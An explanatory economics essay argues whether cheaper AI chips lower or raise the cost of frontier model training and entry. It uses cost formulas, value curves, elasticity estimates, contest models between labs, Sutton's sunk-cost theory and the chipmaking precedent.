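# Why cheaper AI chips may raise frontier training costs instead of widening entry

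## What a frontier training run costs and what "cheaper chips" means

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build their AI models by running enormous calculations on specialised chips, the main input to training. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023, yet training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year.

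One explanation is that the leading AI labs spend the saving on more computing to train a better model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that efficiency gains, including those from new hardware, typically lead companies to "spend more, not less, on training models", because a smarter model is worth so much to them.

If the first claim is right, cheaper chips do not let more companies compete with the leaders, because a newcomer must spend at least as much as before. This claim is about the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, which changes as better models appear. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, reached a similar conclusion from cost growth alone. They found that if the trend continued, the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by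 2027, and only the best-funded organisations could pay for them.

Labs behind the frontier seem to do rather well, though. In late 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek came close to matching US models that Amodei estimated were seven to ten months older, and spent much less money. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes frontier capabilities as likely to be widely available in less than a year. Labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can copy their methods or train on their models' outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates that distillation shrinks that tenfold gap severalfold but probably doesn't close it.

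The two observations are compatible. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that efficiency gains let one company re-create an existing capability with less computing and let another reach a more advanced one with the same resources. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei predicted both that several companies would soon produce models of DeepSeek's quality very cheaply and that several would spend much more on stronger ones. Whether this widens entry depends a good deal on what "cheaper" and "cost" refer to, and pricing a single run is the easiest way to see why.

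### Pricing one run

Compute is the computing work that goes into building or running AI models. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. Most of this work happens on accelerators, chips that carry out many operations at once. The main kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia receives most of the money spent on accelerators, and its H100 is a common standard of comparison. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators.

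Chips fall well short of their specified peak speed during training, partly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work on the model. The H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in a number format common in training, so an H100 that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s has a utilisation of about 40 percent.

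Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert a run into dollars with a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), at 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, needs 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

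The $2 figure is illustrative. Denain and Wu give a range of $1.50 to $3.00, which would put the cost of the same run between $104 million and $208 million. Utilisation matters just as much, and 40 percent is somewhat generous. For pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent on a variant of the H100 with slower connections. At 20 percent, the example run costs about $280 million. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or coding problems and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The model spends much of that stage generating its attempts, which uses the chips less fully. Two runs with the same FLOP count can therefore differ considerably in cost, depending on how the developer divides the work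 between the stages.

If the price halves to $1 and nothing else changes, the lab can train its planned model and save $69 million, or buy more compute.

| Price per chip-hour | Compute bought | Chip-hours | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $139 million |
| $1 | 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $69 million |
| $1 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 139 million | $139 million |
| $1 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 208 million | $208 million |

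Amodei uses invented numbers to illustrate how more compute generally improves a model. In his example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. Each tenfold increase adds 20 points, so doubling the compute adds about six. A lab willing to pay $69 million for those six points would spend the whole saving on extra compute.

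If chip prices halve, a lab that doubles its training compute spends the same as before. Its bill rises only if it more than doubles the compute, which is a stronger claim than saying that labs don't keep the savings. Amodei makes both claims in his essay. He writes that labs put the gains into smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend", which describes a flat bill, and shortly afterwards predicts that spending will keep rising. The high value of a smarter model explains why the bill doesn't fall when chips get cheaper, but it doesn't by itself show that cheaper chips make the bill rise, since spending might have grown anyway. Amodei knows first-hand how one lab budgets, but he was also arguing for export controls on chips, and he supports the spending claim with reasoning rather than financial accounts.

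### Buying the cluster

The upfront cost of a frontier training run is much larger than the hourly price suggests. Frontier developers usually own their chips or have private rental agreements, and somebody has to pay for the whole cluster (the chips, their servers and the network that connects them) before the run starts. Cottier and colleagues therefore give two figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Acquiring the hardware cost about $800 million. The run itself cost $40 million, counting energy and only the share of the hardware's lifetime that the run used.

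They get from one figure to the other by amortising the hardware, which means charging the run only for the value the hardware loses while the run lasts. In their model, a chip loses value because newer chips offer more computing per dollar, not because it wears out. Its value falls at the rate GPUs had been improving, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so after one year it is worth about 72 percent of its purchase price.

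The same method works on the example. Sixty-nine million chip-hours is about 7,900 chip-years. An H100 at $26,000 loses value at an initial rate of about 32 percent a year, so the run uses up some $66 million worth of chips. In the cost breakdown by Cottier and colleagues, chips make up only about half of the hardware bill. With servers and networking the figure comes to roughly $135 million before energy, close to the $139 million from renting. (The two methods don't normally agree so well. Estimates from public rental prices came out about twice as high on average.)

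To finish in 90 days, however, the lab needs about 32,000 chips at once, and on the same assumptions a cluster of that size costs around $1.7 billion. This acquisition cost is often more relevant to questions about entry. Cottier and colleagues recommend using it to judge the capital barrier and the financial risk, and using amortised cost to study the economics of training and deploying models over time. A newcomer can avoid the capital barrier by renting chips, but only if capacity is available. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, on-demand capacity had sold out across all types of GPU.

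### What "cheaper" can mean

The simplest kind of price cut is a lower price for the same chip. According to Epoch AI's price data, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13 percent. Nvidia's relatively high margin may leave room for a larger cut. Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners closer to production cost. At the price Google pays, its TPU v6e offers nearly six times the H100's peak performance per dollar, compared with 1.8 to 2.3 times for Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300. Outside buyers would get less performance per dollar from the TPU than Google does, because they would also have to pay Google a margin. Still, part of the gap is Nvidia's profit, which competition could reduce without anyone designing a better chip. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers.

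A new generation of chips saves money in a different way, by improving price-performance, even though each chip may well cost more. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines price-performance as the calculations per second that each inflation-adjusted dollar buys when someone purchases a GPU. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 cost at its launch in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much. Epoch AI attributes most of the recent progress to new generations, and that progress is uneven. Price-performance barely moved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. Only buyers of new hardware benefit. For a lab that already owns a cluster, the same progress lowers the value of its chips, which is the depreciation in the amortisation formula. These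 figures also use peak speeds from specification sheets, and performance on real workloads can differ substantially.

Rental prices depend on current demand for chips as well as on what the chips can do, so whether compute got cheaper in 2026 depends on whether one means buying it or renting it. SemiAnalysis found that one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That increase raises the cost of the example run from $118 million to $163 million on the same chip, even though better chips were already on sale. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that rental prices rose over 2026 as a whole while the prices users pay for AI output plunged. The rise may have ended, since late in the year The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of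 supply.

### What "cost" can mean

The $140 million in the example covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, the lab also uses compute for smaller-scale experiments, failed attempts, generating training data, and models it never releases. R&D compute includes all of this and the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

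Staying at the frontier for a year means paying for all of it and for staff. Staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of development cost for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined closely. A lab that sells its models also needs compute to serve customers, which raises company-wide spending further. OpenAI's commitments for 2026 come to approximately $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

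Some people confused these two costs when they compared the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model with the billions that US companies spend. Amodei objected that the $6 million covers one training run, while the billions cover whole companies' spending. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly owned would have cost about $1 billion. DeepSeek still appears to have spent less when compared run with run or company with company, but nowhere near a thousand times less.

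The cost of a fixed capability is the cost of training a model to a given level of quality. On Amodei's hypothetical curve, doubling efficiency cuts the cost of solving 40 percent of the coding tasks from $10 million to $5 million. In early 2025 he guessed that such gains, including those from hardware, came to about fourfold a year. The price of using a model has also fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of running models at a given level of benchmark performance has dropped by a factor of five to ten each year. That estimate covers only running an existing model, not what a newcomer would spend to train one.

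A price cut can push these costs in opposite directions. When the hourly price in the example falls to $1, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP costs $69 million to train, whatever anyone else does. Suppose the leader responds by training with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Before the price fell, a newcomer with $139 million could have matched the leader's run. Now the same money buys twice as much compute, but only two-thirds of what the leader uses.

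## How a lab's spending responds when compute gets cheaper

In the last example, the price of a chip-hour halved and the leader tripled its compute, which raised its bill by 50%. A real lab would do that only if the extra compute were worth the money. To see when it would be, suppose a lab with no rivals buys C units of training compute at a price p per unit. The resulting model earns the lab V(C) over its lifetime, and the lab chooses C to maximize V(C) − pC.

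The lab buys compute until the value of one more unit, called the marginal value, falls to the price, p. If the price halves, the lab buys more until the marginal value has halved too, so its total spending depends on how much extra compute that takes. If the marginal value halves whenever compute doubles, the lab doubles its compute and its spending stays the same. If the marginal value falls more slowly, the lab more than doubles its compute and spends more, and if it falls faster, the lab less than doubles its compute and spends less.

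### Three value curves

If a model's value follows a power curve, V = A·C^a, each doubling of compute C raises that value by the same percentage. Here a is between 0 and 1, and A reflects how much money there is to be made. The lab buys compute until its marginal value equals its price, aA·C^(a−1) = p, which gives C = (aA/p)^(1/(1−a)). Its spending, pC, therefore varies as p^(−a/(1−a)) and rises as the price falls. Halving the price doubles spending if a is 0.5 and raises it by 19 percent if a is 0.2.

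If the value a lab gets from compute is logarithmic, V = A·log C, each doubling of compute adds the same number of dollars. The marginal value of compute is A/C, and the lab buys until this equals the price per unit, p. It therefore buys A/p units and spends A in total, regardless of the price.

The third possibility is that value levels off toward a ceiling of A, following V = A(1 − C^(−b)) with b above zero. Spending then varies as p^(b/(1+b)), so it falls when the price falls. At b = 0.5, halving the price cuts spending by about 21 percent.

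Suppose 10^26 FLOP, at $139 million, was the lab's best choice when a chip-hour cost $2. The table shows what the lab does when the price drops to $1.

| Value curve | Compute bought | Bill | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, a = 0.5 | 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP | $278 million | 2 |
| Power, a = 0.2 | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | $165 million | 1.25 |
| Logarithmic | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | 1 |
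| Levelling off, b = 0.5 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | $110 million | 0.67 |

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Spending rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is above one. The leader that tripled its compute had an elasticity of about 1.6, which corresponds to a power curve with an exponent *a* of about 0.37. The lab buys more compute and trains a better model on every curve in the table, so we can't tell which curve labs are on just because they buy more compute as it gets cheaper.

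### Jevons and the rebound effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power would have so many new uses. Economists now call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect, and measure it as a share of the expected saving. Halving the chip price would save the lab in the table $69 million if its compute use stayed the same. On the levelling-off curve it saves only $29 million, a rebound of 59 percent. The rebound is 100 percent on the logarithmic curve and more than 100 percent on the power curves. A rebound above 100 percent is known as the Jevons paradox.

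Writers on AI often invoke the Jevons paradox on weaker grounds. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a surge in demand after DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 at roughly a tenth of the prevailing price, but people buy more of almost anything when it gets cheaper. The paradox requires them to buy so much more that total spending rises. Axios' *AI's compute wars* looks at total spending and calls its growth "Classic Jevons Paradox" because usage is rising faster than compute costs are falling. But usage might have risen quickly anyway, as models improved and more people learned to use them.

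Growth in demand that would have happened anyway can be mistaken for the Jevons paradox. Suppose the price of compute halves over a year while usage triples, so that spending rises by half. If usage would have doubled even at the old price, the price cut raised it by only a further 50 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. Spending would have doubled without the price cut, so cheaper compute reduced what the lab spent.

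In the single-lab model, this kind of growth appears as a rise in A. A lab on the logarithmic curve spends exactly A, so its spending doubles if its market doubles in value, even if chip prices stay the same. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) illustrates how much such growth could matter. In its simulations, varying the price elasticity changed electricity demand by no more than 5 percent, while a stronger response to rising incomes increased mid-century demand by about 150 percent. These results depend on the ranges the modellers chose to test, so they give reason to take income growth seriously but don't measure its effect.

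### Which curve fits AI

Scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and model performance, are a natural guide to the shape of V. The usual measure of performance is loss, or how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls towards a floor as compute grows, and each further improvement takes more compute than the last. If customers paid labs in proportion to reductions in loss, V would follow the levelling-off curve, and cheaper compute would reduce a lab's spending, though only slightly if b were small. At b = 0.05, halving the price of compute cuts spending by about 3 percent.

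Customers pay for useful work, however, and a small improvement in loss may decide whether a model can finish a job at all. In the coding example from Amodei, where each tenfold increase in training cost adds 20 points, the spending response depends on what those points are worth:

- If each step adds the same number of dollars, the lab is on the logarithmic curve and its spending stays flat.
- If each step multiplies the model's value by some factor m, the lab is on a power curve with a equal to log10(m). A 58 percent gain per step gives a = 0.2, and slightly more than a tripling gives a = 0.5.
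- If each step multiplies the value by ten or more, the marginal value never falls, and the lab should buy as much compute as it can finance.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described something like the last of these in a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the socioeconomic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, it would follow a power curve in resources. Super-exponential value eventually outgrows any power curve, which fits Altman's statement that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

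I would not put much weight on this as evidence.

Altman offers no measurements, and he runs a company that needs a lot of investment. Much of the value AI creates for society goes to its users rather than to the lab.

Extra compute can also improve performance on a fixed set of tasks only up to a point. Amodei's line would reach 100 percent at a training cost of $10 billion. Gundlach and colleagues model benchmark scores as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute. Near the bottom, this curve resembles a power curve if it isn't too steep, and near the top it resembles the levelling-off curve. A lab that sold only one kind of work would therefore eventually spend less as compute got cheaper, unless better models made harder and more valuable work possible.

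New training methods can also return labs to a point where a little more spending brings large gains. When Amodei wrote his essay, labs were spending little on reinforcement learning, and he thought that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. A year later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning was scaling as pretraining had, with performance rising with the logarithm of the amount of training.

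### Amodei's argument and the limits of finance

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei starts from what he calls compute multipliers, discoveries that reduce the compute needed for a given result. He says every frontier lab regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2 times, sometimes finds medium ones of about 2 times, and occasionally finds very large ones of about 10 times. In the single-lab model, a twofold multiplier is equivalent to halving the price of compute, because each dollar buys twice as much useful training.

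He then criticises people who expect labs to respond by using fewer chips, because they treat AI as if it were "a single thing of constant quality". A lab that wanted one particular model and saw no value in a better one would indeed have an elasticity of zero and keep the whole saving.

Amodei replies that smarter models are too valuable for labs to stop there, but high value alone doesn't make spending rise. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of billions of dollars in value, a lab's spending stays flat as compute gets cheaper. For spending to rise, the marginal value of compute must fall slowly enough as compute grows, and the lab must be able to collect that value as revenue. Amodei says little about how quickly marginal value falls.

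His argument also depends on the lab having the money, since he describes the reinvestment as "limited only by the company's financial resources". A lab with a fixed budget B buys B/p units of compute at price p. When the price halves, it gets twice the compute and still spends B. The result is the same as on the logarithmic curve, but the reason is different, because this lab would spend more if it could borrow the money.

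A binding budget helps reconcile Amodei's flat bill with his prediction of rising spending. The lab spends what it has at any given moment, and its spending rises as customers and investors provide more money. Cheaper compute may encourage them to provide more by making the next model more impressive, but they might also do so for reasons unrelated to chip prices.

More recent remarks by Amodei suggest that this limit is real. According to Fortune (2026), he explained Anthropic's relatively cautious spending by saying that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. He was confident that the technology would arrive soon but less certain when the revenue would follow. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, and Axios quotes him as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. A lab that caps how much money it will risk behaves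 much like one with a fixed budget. His remarks cover compute for serving customers as well as for training, so the cap on training alone could be looser or tighter.

### What customers do when prices fall

The available elasticity estimates mostly concern customers who buy the output of finished models, which companies usually price per token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models through one interface.

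Comparing prices and usage across all the open-weight models in the paper's data gives an elasticity of 0.55. This is probably too low, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more users. Adjusting for differences between models raises the estimate to 1.08. The paper's preferred method uses the different prices that companies may charge for hosting the same open-weight model. Comparing hosts of the same model on the same day, and adjusting for lasting differences between hosts, gives 1.11, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

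Demirer and colleagues argue against a Jevons effect in the short run, although an elasticity of 1.11 seems to satisfy Jevons's condition. When one host cuts its price, some of its new business comes from other hosts, and OpenRouter's software automatically steers some requests towards cheaper ones. This switching doesn't add to total usage, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. They leave the long run open, since firms may take years to work out what to use AI for.

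Later estimates add uncertainty. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) repeated the three comparisons with more detailed OpenRouter records. The first two estimates were similar to the earlier ones, at 0.45 and 1.17, but under the strictest controls the effect of price was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *State of AI* (2026), another OpenRouter study, found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. Like the 0.55 estimate, that result comes from comparing models of different quality.

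Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7 for a typical model version. They suspect this is too low, because a seller facing an elasticity below one could raise its price, lose some customers and still make more money. Their other methods, which include working backwards from sellers' profit margins, give values up to about 2. All of these estimates include customers who switch between models, so they overstate the response of the market as a whole.

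Raw growth in usage would suggest a far higher elasticity. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. They also estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell 71 percent a year, which comes to about 27-fold over the same period. If falling prices explained all the growth, the elasticity would be nearly 3. Customers may respond much more strongly over years than over days, but new uses, better models and OpenRouter's own popularity probably explain much of the difference.

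### From using models to training them

Even a precise estimate of customers' elasticity would help only a little in predicting training spending. The compute needed to serve customers grows as they use a model more, whereas the lab pays for training once, however many customers it has. The price of a token also reflects software improvements and profit margins, so a 10 percent cut in chip prices may not make tokens 10 percent cheaper.

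Demand for compute to serve customers affects demand for compute to train models. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of serving customers. If usage rises strongly in response, a good model earns more over its lifetime, so it is worth spending more to train. In the short run, however, higher usage can leave fewer chips for training, because both use the same chips. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to a source cited by Axios.

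When a lab decides how much to spend on training, customers' response to better models matters more than their response to lower prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance fell. Developers were evidently putting efficiency gains into more capable and more expensive models, much as Amodei describes for training. But many customers use less capable models. Demirer and colleagues found that 90% of tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025 came from models scoring about 0.6 or lower on an intelligence index, when the best available model scored above 0.7.

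Zhang and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation improvement in capability, about a year of progress at the frontier, multiplies a model's share of usage by around fifteen. To gain as much by cutting its price, a seller would have to divide the price by about fifty on their lowest estimate of price sensitivity, or by about four on their highest. Usage responds most to capability in programming, which makes up half of the usage that OpenRouter classifies, and least in trivia. These results suggest that a better model can be worth a great deal to the lab that sells it, although much of the gain comes from customers who leave other labs' models.

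## How rivalry between labs keeps the entry price high

The lab in the last section had no rivals, so its spending depended only on how much a better model was worth. Real labs compete for the same customers, so each lab's earnings depend on how its model compares with the others. This can keep spending high even if better models don't increase the labs' total earnings.

### A contest for the market

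Economists often treat this kind of rivalry as a contest, in which competitors spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize. The standard version comes from Gordon Tullock, who studied companies and interest groups competing for government favours. Economists have modelled patent races in similar ways since the late 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats a contest as one of the forces that affect how fast AI labs race.

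Suppose n labs compete for a prize V. This is the profit from selling one generation of models, after the cost of serving customers but before the cost of developing the models. Each lab buys C units of compute at price p, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the labs' compute. (The results are the same if the labs divide V in those proportions.) If a lab's rivals have R units between them, it expects to earn

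V × C/(C + R) − pC

One more unit of compute is worth V × R/(C + R)² to the lab, which keeps buying until this equals p. If all the labs are alike, R is (n − 1)C, and the condition becomes

pC = (n − 1)V/n²

The left side is what each lab spends. Each lab receives V/n on average, which leaves V/n² after that spending but before any fixed costs. With a prize of $100 billion and five labs, each lab spends $16 billion and keeps $4 billion on average.

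The price of compute has no effect on spending. Corchón's *The theory of contests* (2007) derives the same result for contests in general, where halving the unit cost of effort doubles the effort and leaves spending unchanged. After chip prices halve, each of the five labs has twice as much compute but still spends $16 billion and still has a one-in-five chance of winning.

The labs would all be better off if each kept its old amount of compute, which now costs only $8 billion per lab. But if four of them did so, the fifth could spend another $8 billion to double its compute and raise its chance of winning from one in five to one in three. That increase is worth $13.3 billion, more than the added compute costs, so an agreement to keep compute at the old level wouldn't hold without enforcement.

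Spending therefore stays the same when compute gets cheaper, as it did on the logarithmic curve in the single-lab model, and rises only if the prize grows.

Doubling a lab's compute may not double its chances. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that a model's performance rises with compute raised to a power β, and that a lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Their labs also divide compute between performance and safety. Without safety, their model is a contest in which each lab spends β(n − 1)V/n². At β = 0.5, five labs spend $8 billion each instead of $16 billion, but this amount still doesn't depend on the price of compute.

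People in laboratory experiments don't follow these formulas closely. *Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2010) collects studies in which spending ranged from about a third below the predicted level to more than three times that level. It also shows that contestants who care only about out-earning one another will together spend as much as the prize is worth. AI labs that want to win for its own sake might spend more than $16 billion each.

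### How many labs can enter

Suppose each lab must also pay F to enter, perhaps for a research team and the experiments it needs before it can train a competitive model. Labs enter as long as V/n² covers this cost, so the number of labs is √(V/F), rounded down. Morgan and colleagues use the same condition, but their F is the value of what a contestant gives up by entering.

With V at $100 billion and F at $4 billion, the fifth lab to enter just breaks even, and a sixth would lose money. Each of the five needs $20 billion to take part, which covers the $4 billion minimum and $16 billion of spending in the contest.

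If F is the cost of a fixed amount of compute, such as 2 billion chip-hours at $2 each, halving the price of chips cuts F to $2 billion. The square root of 50 is just over seven, so two more labs can enter, and the cost of taking part falls to about $14 billion.

But F might instead be a fraction k of whatever a leader spends in the contest. Labs then enter until V/n² = k(n − 1)V/n², which gives

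n = 1 + 1/k

At k = 0.25 there is again room for five labs and F is again $4 billion, but this time halving the price of chips makes no difference. The leaders still spend $16 billion each, so F, at a quarter of that, is still $4 billion, and a sixth lab would still lose money. The prize also cancels out, so even a much larger market would have room for only five labs.

Whether cheaper chips widen entry depends on which of these describes F. Cheaper chips help a newcomer if customers need a model of a certain quality, because the amount of compute it needs is then fixed. If customers want the best model available, the newcomer has to stay close to the leaders, who are buying more compute too. F is probably a mixture of the two. If half of the $4 billion pays for a fixed amount of compute and the other half follows the leaders' spending, the market can support six labs when the price of compute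 halves.

Some of the cost of entry has little to do with chips. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that new labs often have to pay a premium to hire people away from the leading labs. Cheaper chips don't reduce that cost, and might increase it if they make experienced researchers more productive.

But the limit of five labs is sensitive to β. With k still at 0.25, lowering β from 1 to 0.9 raises the limit to nine. At 0.8 or below there is no limit, because the labs spend so little on the contest that each can cover its minimum no matter how many enter. The price of chips still has no effect on the number of labs in these cases, but rivalry no longer keeps that number small.

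Newcomers may also pay more for each useful unit of compute, because their chips cost more or they use them less efficiently. In Corchón's version with unequal costs, contestants whose costs are too high drop out. If four equally efficient labs are competing, a fifth that pays at least a third more than they do for each useful unit of compute would buy none, even if F were zero. Cutting prices by the same percentage for everyone would not change that relative disadvantage.

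### Sutton's theory of escalating costs

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 1991) explains why some industries stay concentrated however large their markets become. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't recover by leaving the market. Technology largely determines some of these costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. As the market grows, that price falls relative to sales, so more firms can afford a factory. In a common version of the theory, the number of firms is the square root of the ratio of market size to sunk cost, as in the contest with a fixed F.

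Other sunk costs are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how large to make them. Advertising and research, which make a product more attractive, are the usual examples. A research project costs the same whether the improved product sells a million units or ten million, so firms in larger markets have reason to spend more on it. If growth instead filled the market with small firms, one of them could outspend the others and take many of their customers. Its rivals would then have to match the spending or leave. The cost of competing therefore rises with the size of the market, and the number of firms may not rise much. Training a frontier model is much like this kind of research project.

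Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Large markets could support many small producers where firms advertised little, as in salt and sugar. But where firms advertised heavily, as in soft drinks and breakfast cereals, a few kept a substantial share even in the largest markets. His theory predicts only the minimum level of concentration, so a market can be more concentrated for other reasons.

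Later studies have mostly supported this. Marín and Siotis's *Innovation and Market Structure* found strong evidence for it in the chemical industry, where they measured research spending market by market. Román's *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (2010) found that in Chile, larger markets were less concentrated in the kinds of retail where such costs were unlikely. Supermarkets, which he presumed to compete more through advertising, were about as concentrated in large markets as in small ones.

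Sunk costs can also keep firms in a market, because a firm that can't get its money back has less reason to leave. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products and found more producers where sunk costs were higher relative to variable costs, after adjusting for market size and the cost of entry. These markets differ from frontier AI because the products were standardised, so firms weren't racing to improve quality, and because an AI lab that gives up on the frontier can still rent out its chips or use them to serve customers.

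How far the theory applies to AI depends on how many customers a better model attracts. In the OpenRouter data from the last section, usage responded strongly to capability, which would encourage escalation, but most usage went to models well below the frontier.

### How cheaper chips could enlarge the prize

Cheaper chips raise a leader's spending in the contest only if they increase V. They do this most directly by making models cheaper to serve. Suppose customers pay the labs $200 billion and serving them takes $100 billion worth of compute, leaving a prize of $100 billion. If chip prices halve while customers pay and use as much as before, serving costs fall to $50 billion and the prize grows to $150 billion.

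| Chip price | Prize | What F depends on | F | Labs | Contest spending per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $100 billion | Either | $4 billion | 5 | $16.0 billion |
| Halved | $100 billion | Fixed compute | $2 billion | 7 | $12.2 billion |
| Halved | $100 billion | A quarter of a leader's spending | $4 billion | 5 | $16.0 billion |
| Halved | $150 billion | Fixed compute | $2 billion | 8 | $16.4 billion |
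| Halved | $150 billion | A quarter of a leader's spending | $6 billion | 5 | $24.0 billion |

The last row is the only one where the bill grows a lot and no new labs enter. In the row above it, the prize grows just as much, but three more labs enter and share it, so each lab spends only slightly more than before the price cut.

The example also assumes that the labs keep the whole saving, but competition may force them to pass it on to customers. If they cut their prices by half and keep the same percentage margin, the prize grows only if usage more than doubles, which requires a price elasticity above one. At 1.11, the preferred OpenRouter estimate from the last section, the prize would grow by about 8 percent. At 0.7, it would shrink by about 19 percent, and the labs' spending would shrink with it. The elasticity for the whole market is probably below 1.11. Cheaper chips could still enlarge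 the prize over several years if they make new uses of AI affordable.

### The chipmaking precedent

As transistors became far cheaper, chip factories became more expensive and fewer companies made leading-edge chips. A leading-edge factory cost about $2 billion in 2000 and costs roughly $20 billion or more today. Counts of manufacturers vary with the definition of leading edge, but about two dozen companies made such chips at the start of the century, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors in volume today.

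Rising factory costs don't fully explain the decline. Worldwide chip sales roughly tripled between 2000 and 2024, from about $200 billion to more than $600 billion. If the market triples and the fixed cost rises tenfold, the square-root formula predicts that the number of firms will fall from 24 to about 13. The actual decline was steeper partly because many companies stopped running leading-edge factories and paid specialists such as TSMC to make their chips. This made entry easier for companies that only design chips, even as manufacturing became more concentrated.

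A more basic problem with the comparison to AI is that transistors are a chip factory's output, made cheap by expensive factories, while chips are an AI lab's input. The history of chipmaking therefore shows that unit prices can fall while entry costs rise, but not that cheaper inputs make entry more expensive. Chipmakers also have less choice about spending, because smaller transistors require certain machines, while a lab can decide to train a smaller model.

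Catching up has been much easier in AI too. Korinek and Vipra note that Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. They took this as a sign of how open the frontier is to anyone willing to spend enough money. It is weaker evidence that newcomers without a backer like Musk could catch up.

### What economists expect for AI

Korinek and Vipra describe a tension similar to the one in the entry condition. As the cost of a state-of-the-art model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer labs. They think this increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. But better models also enlarge the market, and they think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster. They suspect that rising costs were part of the reason Microsoft, Amazon and Google took on staff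 from the smaller labs Inflection, Adept and Character.ai in 2024.

They also describe a feedback loop in which a lab with a better internal model can use it to develop the next one faster, so its lead may grow. In the contest model this is a cost advantage, and a large enough one would drive the other labs out at any chip price.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), concentration is likely because few companies can afford the rising cost of training. Rising costs alone don't explain concentration, though, because larger potential profits can justify more spending. In the model in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026), a lab with a slightly better product can set its price just low enough that its rivals can't profitably compete. A small lead in capability can then win the whole market, which gives labs a strong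 reason to outspend one another.

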